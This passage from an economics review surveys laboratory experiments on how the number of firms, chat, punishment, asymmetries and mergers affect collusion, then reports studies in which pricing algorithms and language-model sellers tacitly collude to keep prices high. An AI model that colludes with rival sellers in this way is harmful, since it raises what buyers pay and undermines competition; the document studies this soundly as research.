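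A single chat was enough to keep output low until the last two rounds, even though everyone knew when the game would end and theory therefore predicts no collusion. The effect seems to depend on whether everyone agreed. Prices barely rose in the 32% of chat groups whose members did not all commit to the same plan, but rose steeply in the rest. The experimenters decided who could chat but not who agreed, so the groups that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with.

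Most groups that reached an agreement divided up the markets, with each firm selling only at home. Each of the three firms could instead have sold a third of the monopoly quantity in every market, which would have left them less to gain from cheating. But dividing the markets was easier to describe and check, and it lasted at least as well.

The chat worked less well when the three firms had to share a single market with the same payoffs. Prices were significantly lower, and output had moved back towards the Nash level by the end. One conversation can apparently keep a clear division of territory in place for a good while, but a shared restriction on output is harder to maintain.

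Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) compared open talk with non-binding price announcements, mainly in price-setting markets of two and three firms. Open talk led to nearly the monopoly price at both sizes, while announcements had a moderate effect with two firms and none with three. A firm that announces a price does not learn from the announcement whether its rivals accept the proposal, and this uncertainty grows with the number of rivals.

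### Punishing one firm instead of the whole market

Multiple markets also let firms target a punishment at a particular rival. Suppose the three firms in Freitag and colleagues' experiment have divided the markets, so that each sells 36 units in its home market and earns 1,296 per round. If firm 2 then also sells in firm 1's market, it earns an extra 324 in the first round.

Firm 1 can respond with a general price war, in which all three firms sell everywhere and each earns 972. Or it can sell in firm 2's home market and leave alone firm 3, which did nothing wrong. Firms 1 and 2 then share two markets and earn 1,152 each, while firm 3 still earns 1,296. Targeting firm 2 reduces firm 1's profit by 144 per round instead of 324, so firm 1 is more likely to go through with the punishment.

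But the milder response also costs the cheat only 144 per round, instead of 324 in a general war. Firm 2 is deterred from entering firm 1's market at a discount factor of 0.50 if it expects a general war, but only at 0.69 if it expects the milder response. A threat that firms are more willing to carry out is not necessarily a better deterrent. This may partly explain why individual records, which let a firm identify the cheat, had so little effect in the experiment.

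Firms that sell in a single market can't aim a price cut or an increase in output at one rival. In *Collusion among many firms*, Roux and Thöni (2015) let participants in some Cournot markets punish a particular firm by means other than their output. They ran markets of two, four, six and eight firms with and without this option. Targeted punishment increased collusion at every market size, and beyond two firms its effect grew with the number of firms. Without it, as Hanaki and Masiliūnas note, collusion fell as the number of firms rose, which is the usual pattern.

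Roux and Thöni suggest that this may reverse the conventional wisdom that fewer firms collude more easily. The worked example suggests how this could happen. The gain from cheating once on the collusive outcome rises from 153 with two firms to 345 with four, 425 with six and 469 with eight, but the number of loyal firms that can share the punishment rises faster. To cancel the gain, each loyal firm would have to cut the cheat's profit by 153 in a pair, 115 in a group of four, 85 in a group of six and 67 in a group of eight. In a price war, by contrast, every loyal firm bears the cost of the punishment, however many there are.

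This arithmetic holds only if the loyal firms share the job of punishing. Each would rather leave it to the others, and in the eight-firm price-setting market described above, most members were unwilling to punish anyone. Large silent groups collude less to begin with, so they have more room to improve, which is also why talk helped groups of four more than pairs. An effect that grows with the number of firms therefore means that targeted punishment narrows the gap between small and large markets, but eight firms need not end up colluding more than four.

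Firms outside the laboratory can sometimes target punishment at defectors. *Hit where it hurts* examines an association of pharmacies in India that acted as a cartel and cut off supplies to members who defected. This kind of punishment requires an organisation that controls something its members need, which rivals who only watch each other's prices don't have.

### What talk does and when it works

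Chat logs show that participants' most basic use of talk was to choose a plan. In Fonseca and Normann's silent markets, no two-firm market had both firms charging 100 after the fifth round, although 100 was the obvious price and prices in these markets averaged 50. When firms could talk, every firm charged 100 in the first round in 14 of the 24 groups. In the quantity-setting markets, the numbers 25, 12 and 8 were among the most common words in the chats of two, four and six firms respectively. These are roughly the outputs per firm that maximise joint profit, and participants worked them out without a payoff table.

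Talk also reassured participants that the others would go along. Agreeing on 100 is useless to a participant who expects one of seven rivals to charge 99. In nearly all of Freitag and colleagues' groups, participants appealed to their common benefit and asked each other questions, often seeking a plain yes. Threats, which sustain collusion in the theory, were uncommon, and the two people who classified the messages often disagreed about what counted as one.

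Chat also gave firms a way to settle disputes. In one of Fonseca and Normann's pairs, a participant who had undercut apologised and offered to charge 100 in the next round while the rival charged 99, so that both would have gained equally. A firm cannot make that offer with prices alone, because the rival would have to guess what a sudden high price meant. In the six-firm quantity markets, participants often referred to individual firms by their letters. Fonseca and colleagues think they did this mostly to reprimand someone, so chat may also have given larger groups a mild form of targeted punishment.

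These results came from conditions that favoured collusion. Every firm was in the chat and could read every message. In a price-setting market, a single firm outside the chat could take all the buyers by undercutting the others at 99. The firms were also identical, so a proposal to treat everyone equally had no obvious loser.

In most of these experiments the firms could also talk again before every round, which let them deal with a cheat immediately, and talking carried no risk. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2020), in *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, added the risk of fines to some three-firm price-setting markets with a chat. When nobody could fine the firms, they kept almost perfectly to the collusive price. In the other markets, a participant playing the competition authority could read the chat after a random check or a confession and impose fines.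 There the firms talked less openly about prices, and fewer markets reached the collusive price. Andres and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the fall in prices to the vaguer talk.

Finally, participants could see afterwards whether the others had kept to the agreement. They did not always need to know who had broken it, since Freitag and colleagues' groups kept their promises just as well when they saw only combined sales. A firm that saw another firm's goods in its home market knew that someone had broken the agreement. Collusion appears to be weaker without such evidence. In an experiment by Davis and Holt (1998), sellers could conspire on posted prices and then give buyers discounts. Prices and profits were lower when the discounts were secret than when the sellers could partly infer them from sales figures.

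## Unequal firms, capacity limits and mergers

In most of the experiments described so far, every firm had the same costs and could sell as much as it liked. Real firms differ, and a merger usually makes them differ more, because it creates one larger firm while its rivals stay the same size. Engel notes that competition authorities in the US and Europe can prohibit a merger merely because it makes tacit collusion more likely. A merger should help collusion by reducing the number of firms, but if it also makes them less equal, that should hinder collusion.

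### Why an unequal pair has no obvious deal

Suppose firm 1's unit cost in the worked example is still 1, but firm 2's is 13. At the Nash outcome firm 1 sells 37 units and firm 2 sells 25, at a price of 38. Joint profit is highest if firm 1 sells 49.5 units and firm 2 closes. Firm 2 would accept that only for a payment of at least 625 a round, and participants in these experiments usually can't pay each other. Cartels sometimes find ways to make such transfers. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a Canadian petrol cartel whose members did so by adjusting the delays between their price changes.

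Without payments, the firms have to agree on how much each will sell.

| Arrangement | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash outcome | 1,369 | 625 |
| Equal outputs, 24.75 each | 1,225 | 928 |
| Both cut by the same percentage, to a total of 49.5 | 1,462 | 748 |
| Both cut by the same percentage, to a total of 43.5 | 1,441 | 763 |

Selling equal amounts, as two identical firms naturally would, leaves firm 1 worse off here than competing. Both firms gain if they cut output by the same percentage, but they disagree about how far to cut. Firm 1 prefers a total output of 49.5. Firm 2 has higher costs, so it prefers a higher price and a total output of 43.5.

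Firm 1 is also harder to keep colluding. If both firms cut output to a total of 49.5, firm 1 can gain 100 by cheating once but loses 93 in every later round, while firm 2 can gain 77 but loses 123. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.52 for firm 1 and 0.38 for firm 2. *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* (Mason, 2018) argues that the low-cost firm may therefore need more than a proportional share, which the other firm is likely to think unfair.

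However, a pair of identical firms has a threshold of 0.53, so this unequal pair needs no more patience than an identical one. The unequal firms lack an arrangement that both would think of without talking.

### Unequal pairs in the laboratory

Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, ran quantity-setting markets with 19 pairs of low-cost firms, 21 pairs of high-cost firms and 25 mixed pairs. The game lasted at least 35 rounds. Mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs with equal costs and took longer to settle down.

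Mason (2018) reanalysed the low-cost pairs and the mixed pairs. He estimated how each participant's output depended on both firms' outputs in the previous three rounds, and used this to estimate the level at which outputs would settle. In both kinds of market, joint profit was highest at a total output of 48.

| Firm | Nash output | Estimated long-run output |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm in a low-cost pair | 32 | 29.2 |
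| Low-cost firm in a mixed pair | 36 | 33.2 |
| High-cost firm in a mixed pair | 24 | 24.5 |

The collusion index, measured from Nash, is about 0.35 for the equal pairs and 0.19 for the mixed pairs. In the mixed pairs, only the low-cost firm produced less than its Nash output. At these outputs it earns about 2% less than at Nash, and its rival earns 12% more.

Mason concludes that the small seller spoils cooperation. But the estimates for the mixed pairs are imprecise, with standard errors of 2.0 units for the low-cost firm and 4.3 for the high-cost firm, so neither firm's output differs significantly from the Nash level. The equal pairs did restrain output significantly. Inequality therefore fairly clearly hurt collusion in this experiment, but it is much less clear which firm was responsible.

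Mason suggests that a small seller might resist because participants dislike earning less than their rival, or because small sellers are less patient. The second reason is implausible in the laboratory, because both participants faced the same 20% chance that each round from the 35th on would be the last. He sees a similar pattern in how members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, kept to their quotas. In 1982 Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, sold 9% less than its quota, while Iran sold twice its quota and Venezuela 30% more than its own.

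Fischer and Normann (2019), in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, studied pairs of firms with unequal costs, both with and without the chance to talk. Pairs that could not talk essentially played the Nash outcome. When they could talk, the inefficient firm gained at the efficient firm's expense, as it would in the example above if the firms agreed to sell equal quantities. Talking brought identical quantity-setting firms close to the full collusive profit, so it seems to help firms agree to collude more easily than it helps them agree on how to share the gains.

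Two other experiments suggest that the failure of silent unequal pairs is not a quirk of one design:

- Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) let two firms with unequal costs choose when to commit to an output. Theory favoured an outcome in which the low-cost firm moves first and the other adapts. Moving at the same time was the most common result, and average outputs were in line with the ordinary Nash prediction.
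- Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, found that equal pairs cooperated more when both firms knew each other's profits. In unequal pairs this knowledge had no effect on total output, although the low-cost firm's share of it grew.

Experiments with price-setting pairs gave a similar result. *Essays on pricing in experimental duopoly markets*, from Purdue University, studied price-matching guarantees, which are promises to match a rival's lower price. These guarantees remove the gain from undercutting, and they raised prices significantly among equal firms. When firms had unequal costs, participants used the guarantees less, and prices were lower on average and moved more slowly towards the collusive level.

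### When no firm can serve the whole market

In the price-setting markets described earlier, a firm that undercuts its rivals can sell to every buyer. Capacity limits make undercutting less tempting, because the firm may be unable to supply all the buyers it attracts. They also weaken the punishment for undercutting, because rivals may be unable to take away all of the firm's buyers in a price war.

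Fonseca and Normann (2008), in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, used a market with 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. The firms had no costs and could make 402 units in total. Buyers bought from the cheapest firm until it ran out, then from the next cheapest.

Suppose two firms each have a capacity of 201 units. If both charge 100, each sells 150 units and earns 15,000. A firm that undercuts slightly sells all 201 units and earns almost 20,100. Collusion then collapses, but a firm can always earn 9,900 by charging 100 and selling to the 99 buyers its rival can't serve. Its average profit at the Nash outcome is also 9,900. The critical discount factor is (20,100 − 15,000)/(20,100 − 9,900) = 0.50.

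With three firms with a capacity of 134 each, the same three profits are 10,000, 13,400 and 3,200, and the critical discount factor falls to 0.33. Without capacity limits, a third firm would raise it from 0.50 to 0.67. A third firm makes collusion easier here because total capacity stays the same and each firm is smaller, so two rivals can leave a cheating firm with very few buyers.

In general, the critical discount factor in this model equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. A merger that enlarges the largest firm therefore makes collusion harder. It also gives that firm more buyers whom nobody else can serve, so its Nash price rises. The result depends on every firm being needed to serve all the buyers. If the firms could together serve every buyer with one firm missing, a price war would again push the price down to cost.

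### Separating size from number

Fonseca and Normann ran six markets for each of four capacity distributions, using 60 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London. Each market lasted at least 30 rounds, with a 5/6 chance of another round each time after that. The table gives average prices from round 11 on, weighted by units sold.

| Capacities | Nash price | Critical discount factor | Average price | Collusion index from Nash |
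|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 32 | 0.33 | 64.7 | 0.48 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 48 | 0.40 | 43.6 | −0.08 |
| 201, 201 | 66 | 0.50 | 78.4 | 0.37 |
| 268, 134 | 83 | 0.67 | 73.4 | −0.57 |

If two of the three equal firms merge, the result is the market in the last row. Going from three firms to two while holding inequality constant raised the price by about 20 points, and inequality lowered it by about 12, each with a standard error of about 5. The merger both reduces the number of firms and makes them unequal. In the regression, it raised the price by a statistically insignificant 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 21.

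It isn't clear that the 20-point difference is an effect of the number of firms on collusion. Pairs have a much higher Nash price than trios here, because each firm in a pair has more buyers to itself. Relative to the Nash price, the three equal firms were slightly more collusive than the two equal firms, as the critical discount factors would suggest. Buyers paid more with two firms mainly because those firms could charge more without colluding.

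Even the equal firms' restraint may not have been collusion. All the firms in an equal market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases and never twice in a row, which is not the pattern stable collusion would produce. Fonseca and Normann accept that their data could reflect single-round behaviour, and claim only that prices move as if one theory or the other were true.

Prices in the two unequal markets were below the Nash price, which a failure to collude can't explain. The firm with 268 units could earn 16,600 by charging 100 to the 166 buyers its rival couldn't serve, so it should never have charged less than about 62. Its predicted median price was 100, but the actual median was 74. The participants who played large firms apparently did not use their advantage fully. An experienced dominant firm might, and a merger like this would then raise prices by more than it did in the laboratory.

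A common remedy for an authority concerned about a merger is to make the merged firm hand capacity to a smaller rival. In this market, that would change the two firms' capacities from 268 and 134 to 201 each. The price was about 5 points higher in the market with equal capacities. The difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.085), but it suggests that a remedy meant to restore balance can make collusion easier.

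### A merger that shouldn't pay

In a Cournot market with identical constant costs, theory predicts that most mergers reduce the merging firms' combined profit. In the worked example, four firms each earn 392. If two merge, the three remaining firms each earn 613, so the merged firm earns less than the 784 the two firms earned together before. The firms outside the merger gain because total output falls.

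Economists call this the merger paradox. *The Merger-Paradox* cites a 1983 result that, with linear demand and costs, a merger can be profitable only if at least 80% of the firms take part. If four of the five firms in the example merge, they just meet this threshold, and their combined profit is 1,089 both before and after the merger.

Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007), in *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*, merged two firms in quantity-setting markets that started with three or four firms. Total output after the merger was close to the Nash prediction for the new number of firms, but the merged firm produced significantly more than its competitors, so the mergers were not unprofitable.

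Huck and colleagues used control treatments to trace this to aspiration levels, the targets people judge their results against. A merged firm's natural target is what its two original firms earned together. In the worked example, after a merger from four firms to three, the Nash total is 74.25 units. The merged firm would need to sell 31.7 of these, instead of an equal share of 24.75, to earn 784 again. The other two firms would then sell 21.3 each and earn 527, more than the 392 they each earned before the merger, so they have some reason to accept this split.

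The merged firm took a larger share than its otherwise equal rival because it had previously been two firms, not because of its costs or capacity. This inequality makes collusion harder if firms can no longer take an equal split for granted. Consistent with this, output in the merged markets stayed close to the Nash level instead of moving towards the collusive level.

### Price-setting markets after a merger

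Douglas Davis and Charles Holt (1994) ran the first well-known merger experiment, in markets where five sellers posted prices. In one variation, they moved capacity between sellers so that the large ones could profitably raise their prices alone. In another, they also reduced the number of sellers to three. According to Gomez-Martinez (2017), in *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms*, the power to raise prices alone had a stronger effect than the reduction in the number of sellers. Davis and Wilson (2006), in *Strategic Buyers, Horizontal Mergers and Synergies*, studied markets with four sellers in which mergers lowered the merged firm's costs. These savings offset the harm from concentration.

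Gomez-Martinez studied collusion through communication. He compared markets of three big and three small firms with markets in which one big and one small firm had merged, leaving five. Every five rounds, each firm could pay to join a chat with the others who had joined. Average prices were 20% lower with the merger, but the difference was not significant. Among markets where the firms in the chat had enough capacity to make a cartel profitable, prices were more than 30% lower with the merger, which was significant, and cartels lasted 4.8 rounds on average instead of 8.9. This second comparison is less reliable than the first, because firms chose whether to join the chat.

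In all these experiments the experimenter decided who merged, but Darai, Roux and Schneider (2019), in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion*, let participants decide. Four firms competed in the same price-setting market as in Fonseca and Normann's chat experiment. After every ten rounds, participants had two minutes to make and accept merger offers. A participant who accepted gave up control of their firm's price, and the owners of the combined firms shared their later profits equally.

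The average price was 23 with four firms, 11 with three, 44 with two and 99 with one. The drop from four firms to three was statistically significant, which is the opposite of the number effect. But four-firm markets that were about to merge already had lower prices, averaging 17.5 against 36.2 in those that were not, although this difference was not significant. Low prices prompted merger offers, so the three-firm average may be low because the more competitive groups were the ones that merged. The paper's figures also need checking, since it analyses 23 markets but reports 64 participants in this condition, enough for only 16.

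Participants sent most of their offers to the maverick, the firm that undercut the others. Buying out a maverick should help the rest to collude, but mavericks were no more willing than other firms to accept, because undercutting can be more profitable than merging. If all four firms combine and charge 100, each original owner gets 7,500 a round. A firm that undercuts everyone and serves all 300 buyers earns more than that at any price above 25.

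Mergers were popular even among firms that were already colluding. In a version with chat, groups of four charged 99 on average, yet five of the seven groups merged into a monopoly. Their messages show that they mostly wanted to prevent collusion from breaking down in the last rounds.

### From four firms to three

The capacity model shows why a merger can hurt buyers while making collusion harder. Suppose the firms can make 400 units in total, and there are 320 buyers who will each pay up to 100.

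| Market | Critical discount factor | Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms of 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| One firm of 200 and two of 100 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Three firms of 133 | 0.33 | 50 |

A merger between two of the four firms doubles the patience needed for collusion but triples the Nash price. An authority that considered only tacit collusion would welcome this merger, even though buyers would pay more.

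The experimental evidence mostly indicates that a merger from four firms to three that leaves one dominant firm does not increase tacit collusion, and probably reduces it. Huck and colleagues tested this merger in quantity-setting markets and found output near the Nash equilibrium. In Horstmann's price-setting markets, three firms, one of them stronger, colluded less than four equal firms. However, the two groups come from separate experiments, and the stronger firm's advantage came from a better product, not a merger.

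Experiments have found that inequality between firms hinders tacit collusion, whether the firms differ in costs, capacities or products, and in both price and quantity markets. It is much less certain that this effect outweighs the loss of a fourth firm, because most of these comparisons rest on six to twelve markets of each kind and the size of the dominant firm's advantage varies between experiments.

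Differences in firm size may hinder tacit collusion without hindering cartels. Ganslandt points out in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* that members of real cartels are often unequal in size, and suggests this is because organising a cartel has a fixed cost. A firm has to be large enough to find that cost worth paying, while its smaller rivals need enough profit to stay in the cartel. Moderate inequality best satisfies both conditions. A dominant firm could therefore make a cartel more likely even as it makes tacit collusion less likely.

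## Whether pricing algorithms and language models show the same number effect

Since about 2020, many market experiments have used computer programs as sellers. Some are reinforcement learners, which start with no knowledge of the market and adjust their prices over hundreds of thousands of rounds according to the profit each price brings. Others are language models such as GPT-4, which receive written instructions to run a firm and often settle on a price within a few hundred rounds. Neither kind earns money or dislikes losing it as people do. If collusion among programs falls as sellers are added, the number effect can't depend entirely on human psychology.

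### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Much of this work builds on Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation it could face. Here a situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

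new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor, which was 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest score. It often picks a price at random at the start, but almost never does so by the end.

The sellers offered slightly different products that each cost 1 per unit to make. With two sellers, the Nash price was 1.47 and the collusive price 1.92. Calvano and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times, ending each run once no program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. The collusion index, calculated from profits with Nash as zero, averaged 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. These falls of 21 and 8 points are close to the falls of 26 and 8 points that Horstmann estimated from his students' profits.

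Part of the fall occurs because learning is harder with more sellers. The table grows to about 50,000 scores with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, so the same amount of experimenting tests each price less thoroughly. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs experiment more, the three-seller index rose to about 0.75, which removed roughly half of the fall from two sellers to three.

The researchers also forced one program in a pair to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. No program learned grim trigger, under which a single random price cut would have locked both sellers into low prices.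 Punishments lasted longer and were generally harsher with three or four sellers.

### Training time and doubts about the punishments

At typical settings, the pairs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in simulations beforehand, but when Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Further training reversed most of that drop in less than a tenth of the original training time. The programs had mostly learned to collude with one particular partner, which limits how much a firm could gain from training in advance.

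The results also depend on the learning method. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a proof that collusion disappears if programs update the scores of all their prices together, not just the price they charged. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning programs in pairs that sold identical goods. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, although some took millions of rounds.

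Critics also doubt that the high prices are collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Abada and Lambin's argument that the programs experiment too little to discover that undercutting pays. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports an average index of 0.67 across 1,024 trained pairs, with the same pattern of punishment. In all but one pair, however, at least one program could have earned more by pricing differently. Calvano and colleagues had found no such opportunity in about half of their runs, and in the others the missed profit was usually small. The 2026 count includes pairs no matter how small the missed profit, so it doesn't show on its own that the punishments fail to deter.

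Collusion also falls with more sellers under other learning methods, though its level varies widely. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports a collusion index of about 0.30 with two sellers, 0.25 with three and less with four. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes simulations in which profits fell quickly as firms were added but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten.

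### One algorithm among human sellers

In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) replaced one human seller with a simple program that did not learn. The program followed a version of tit-for-tat adapted to more than two players. Tit-for-tat is the rule of cooperating at first and then copying what others did last. Prices in three-firm markets were significantly higher with the program than with three human sellers. An earlier version of the paper, *Hybrid collusion*, also reports on four-firm markets, where the program made no significant difference.

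Strategic uncertainty could explain both results. Suppose each human rival cooperates with probability 0.8, and the program always cooperates as long as others do. Replacing one human rival with the program raises the chance that all of a participant's rivals cooperate from 0.64 to 0.80 in a three-firm market, and from 0.51 to 0.64 in a four-firm market. The participant then faces the same uncertainty as in an all-human market with one firm fewer. For the four-firm market, that means a human trio, and human trios often fail to collude. But whether participants knew for certain that a program was present made no significant difference. They may instead have learned from its prices that cooperating was profitable.

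Werner (2025) compared human sellers with self-learning pricing programs in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose each time a program replaced a person. With three firms, programs weakened competition only when most of the firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

Experiments like these assign programs to firms, but a real firm can refuse to use one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) argues that studies that ignore this choice may overstate the risk of collusion, because pricing by hand could be a profitable way to cheat. In Normann and Sternberg's markets, the firms that used the program earned significantly less than their rivals, which would give them a reason to drop it.

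### Pairs of language models

Language models don't need the long training because they already have general knowledge of markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or the demand formula. Prices quickly rose well above the Nash equilibrium level.

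Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. Repeating the focus on long-run profit led to nearly the full collusive profit, while mentioning that a lower price could increase sales led to lower prices. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

Several later studies also tested pairs:

- In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), pairs that chose quantities of two goods divided the market, with each firm withdrawing from the good that its rival could make more cheaply.
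- *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found prices above Nash when two language models faced each other, but close to Nash when one faced a program that always chose its best reply.
- Bichler and colleagues found that pairs of language models kept prices high if they set a price every round and saw the full history of rival prices. Pairs that saw only summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price.

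These results show that pairs of language models can collude and that the set-up strongly affects whether they do. Results for pairs alone can't show whether a third or fourth seller would change the outcome.

### From two to five language models

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers from two to five. Every seller was a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained to reason before it answers. The prompt contained the number of sellers, the unit cost, a discount factor of 0.95, a record of up to 100 past rounds that included rivals' prices, and an instruction to maximise discounted profit. They ran each market size ten times for at most 1,000 rounds, and ended a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 rounds.

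The table adds the Nash and collusive prices for each market size, calculated from the demand formula, and shows the average prices as collusion indices measured from the Nash price.

| Sellers | Nash price | Collusive price | Average price | Rounds until prices settled | Index, prices | Index, profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 195 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 208 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
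| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 542 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | Never | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Collusion again fell from two sellers to four, but three sellers colluded more than two. The four-seller profit index is almost the same as that of Calvano and colleagues' programs. With five sellers, prices never settled, so the reported price is the lowest in the final round, which probably understates what the sellers charged on average.

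Keppo and colleagues describe prices with five sellers as only 3% above the competitive level, but they measure every market against the two-seller Nash price of 1.47. The average price exceeds each market's own Nash price by 22% with two sellers, 46% with three, 23% with four and 15% with five.

The time until prices settled is weaker evidence than the prices. Five prices are less likely than two to stay within 5% of one another, even if each seller behaves the same way. Prices can also settle without collusion, as they did at the Nash price for pairs told to care only about immediate profit. All the results on the number of sellers come from one model and one prompt. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their other tests with GPT-5-mini, but only with pairs, which charged 2.31, well above the collusive price.

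*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. Lee ran four-seller markets with the same demand formula, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, and each seller saw the last 20 rounds. Each kind of market had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the index below covers the last 50 rounds of each run.

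| Sellers in the market | Average opening price | Index, profits | Runs near the collusive profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 0.79 | 17 |
| Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 0.72 | 16 |
| Four copies of DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Four copies of GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | −0.15 | 4 |
| One of each | – | 0.02 | 3 |

In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 runs, the price drifted far above the collusive level, and the sellers lost too many buyers to profit from the higher price. Its negative score therefore does not mean that it competed.

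Four language models can collude almost fully without talking, which groups of four people rarely do. Lee did not vary the number of sellers, so his results don't show whether the same models would collude more in pairs. The gap between the best and worst models with four sellers is larger than the gap between three and five sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. A number effect measured with one model may therefore not apply to another.

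### How far the three explanations apply to programs

The incentive to collude affects both kinds of program. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. Keppo and colleagues' pairs charged 1.80 when both were prompted to value future profit, 1.62 when only one was, and 1.47 when neither was. By contrast, the human participants in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment did not respond to the discount factor.

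The critical discount factor can't explain why collusion falls with more sellers. In this market it is about 0.39 with two sellers, 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five, all far below the actual discount factor of 0.95. As with people, a stronger temptation to cheat can explain the fall only if it affects behavior even when collusion remains an equilibrium.

Strategic uncertainty is harder to apply to algorithms and language models. A Q-learner has no beliefs about its rivals beyond what its scores reflect. Language models can write about their rivals, and Keppo and colleagues interpreted the reasons their sellers gave as more cautious in larger markets. Those reasons come from a few example runs and may not be what determined the prices.

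Copies of one model also share their training, so their choices may be correlated. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. If rivals are likely to make the same choice, adding a fourth copy creates much less uncertainty about what they will do than adding an unrelated fourth seller. The number effect would then be weaker among copies than among different models.

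The evidence on whether copies of one model collude more than different models do is mixed. Lee's market in which each seller ran a different model scored 0.02, while the four markets of copies averaged 0.40. The difference was significant on its own (p = 0.017) but not after correcting for the seven mixed markets he tested (p = 0.117). According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies. Both results are compatible with a small effect of shared training, and neither study varied the number of sellers.

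Language models can act as if a price war were costly without fearing losses. Fish and colleagues paused some runs and replaced a seller's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The seller then charged substantially more, so the text affected the price. But such text doesn't guarantee high prices. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in its notes in 53% of rounds and Claude in only 4%, yet Claude colluded far more.

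The explanation that sellers learn from past rounds fits the Q-learners best, because their scores come only from experience and are harder to learn when there are more sellers. It also partly fits the language models. Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut them after that, they cut their own price in the next round only about one time in five. One seller could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged. High prices in these markets seem to have lasted mainly because few sellers tried undercutting them, and adding sellers increases the number that might.

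## Whether laboratory results carry over to real industries

Students and self-learning programs collude less when they have more rivals, and so do language models, though less consistently. But experimenters designed all of these markets, including how the game ended, what the sellers could see and how much they earned. If changing such details could remove this effect, there would be little reason to expect it in real industries.

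Groups of four usually score close to zero on the collusion index, so changes to the design can rarely lower their scores much. The effect of the number of firms therefore grows when a design helps pairs collude and shrinks when it helps larger groups collude.

### How the game ends and how long it lasts

Pairs of firms collude even when they know which round is last. In theory, a known last round rules out collusion for any number of firms, so the number of firms should have no effect. About 80% of the laboratory studies of regulation that Horstmann reviewed had a fixed ending, and the median study lasted 20 rounds.

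Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have directly tested whether the way a game ends affects cooperation, and their results disagree. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared a known end, an unknown end and two versions of a random end, and found no significant difference in cooperation. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used games of fixed length as controls for games with a random end, and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that people defected more when they expected a longer interaction, even at the same discount rate. A random end might increase the effect of the number of firms by giving pairs an opportunity to collude that groups of four seldom use, but this is only an inference, because these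 experiments did not vary group size.

The number of firms affects prices more under fixed matching, where subjects face the same rivals in every round. Orzen's experiment is the best evidence, because fixed matching raised prices in pairs but not in groups of four. Fixed matching is also more realistic, since real competitors meet repeatedly.

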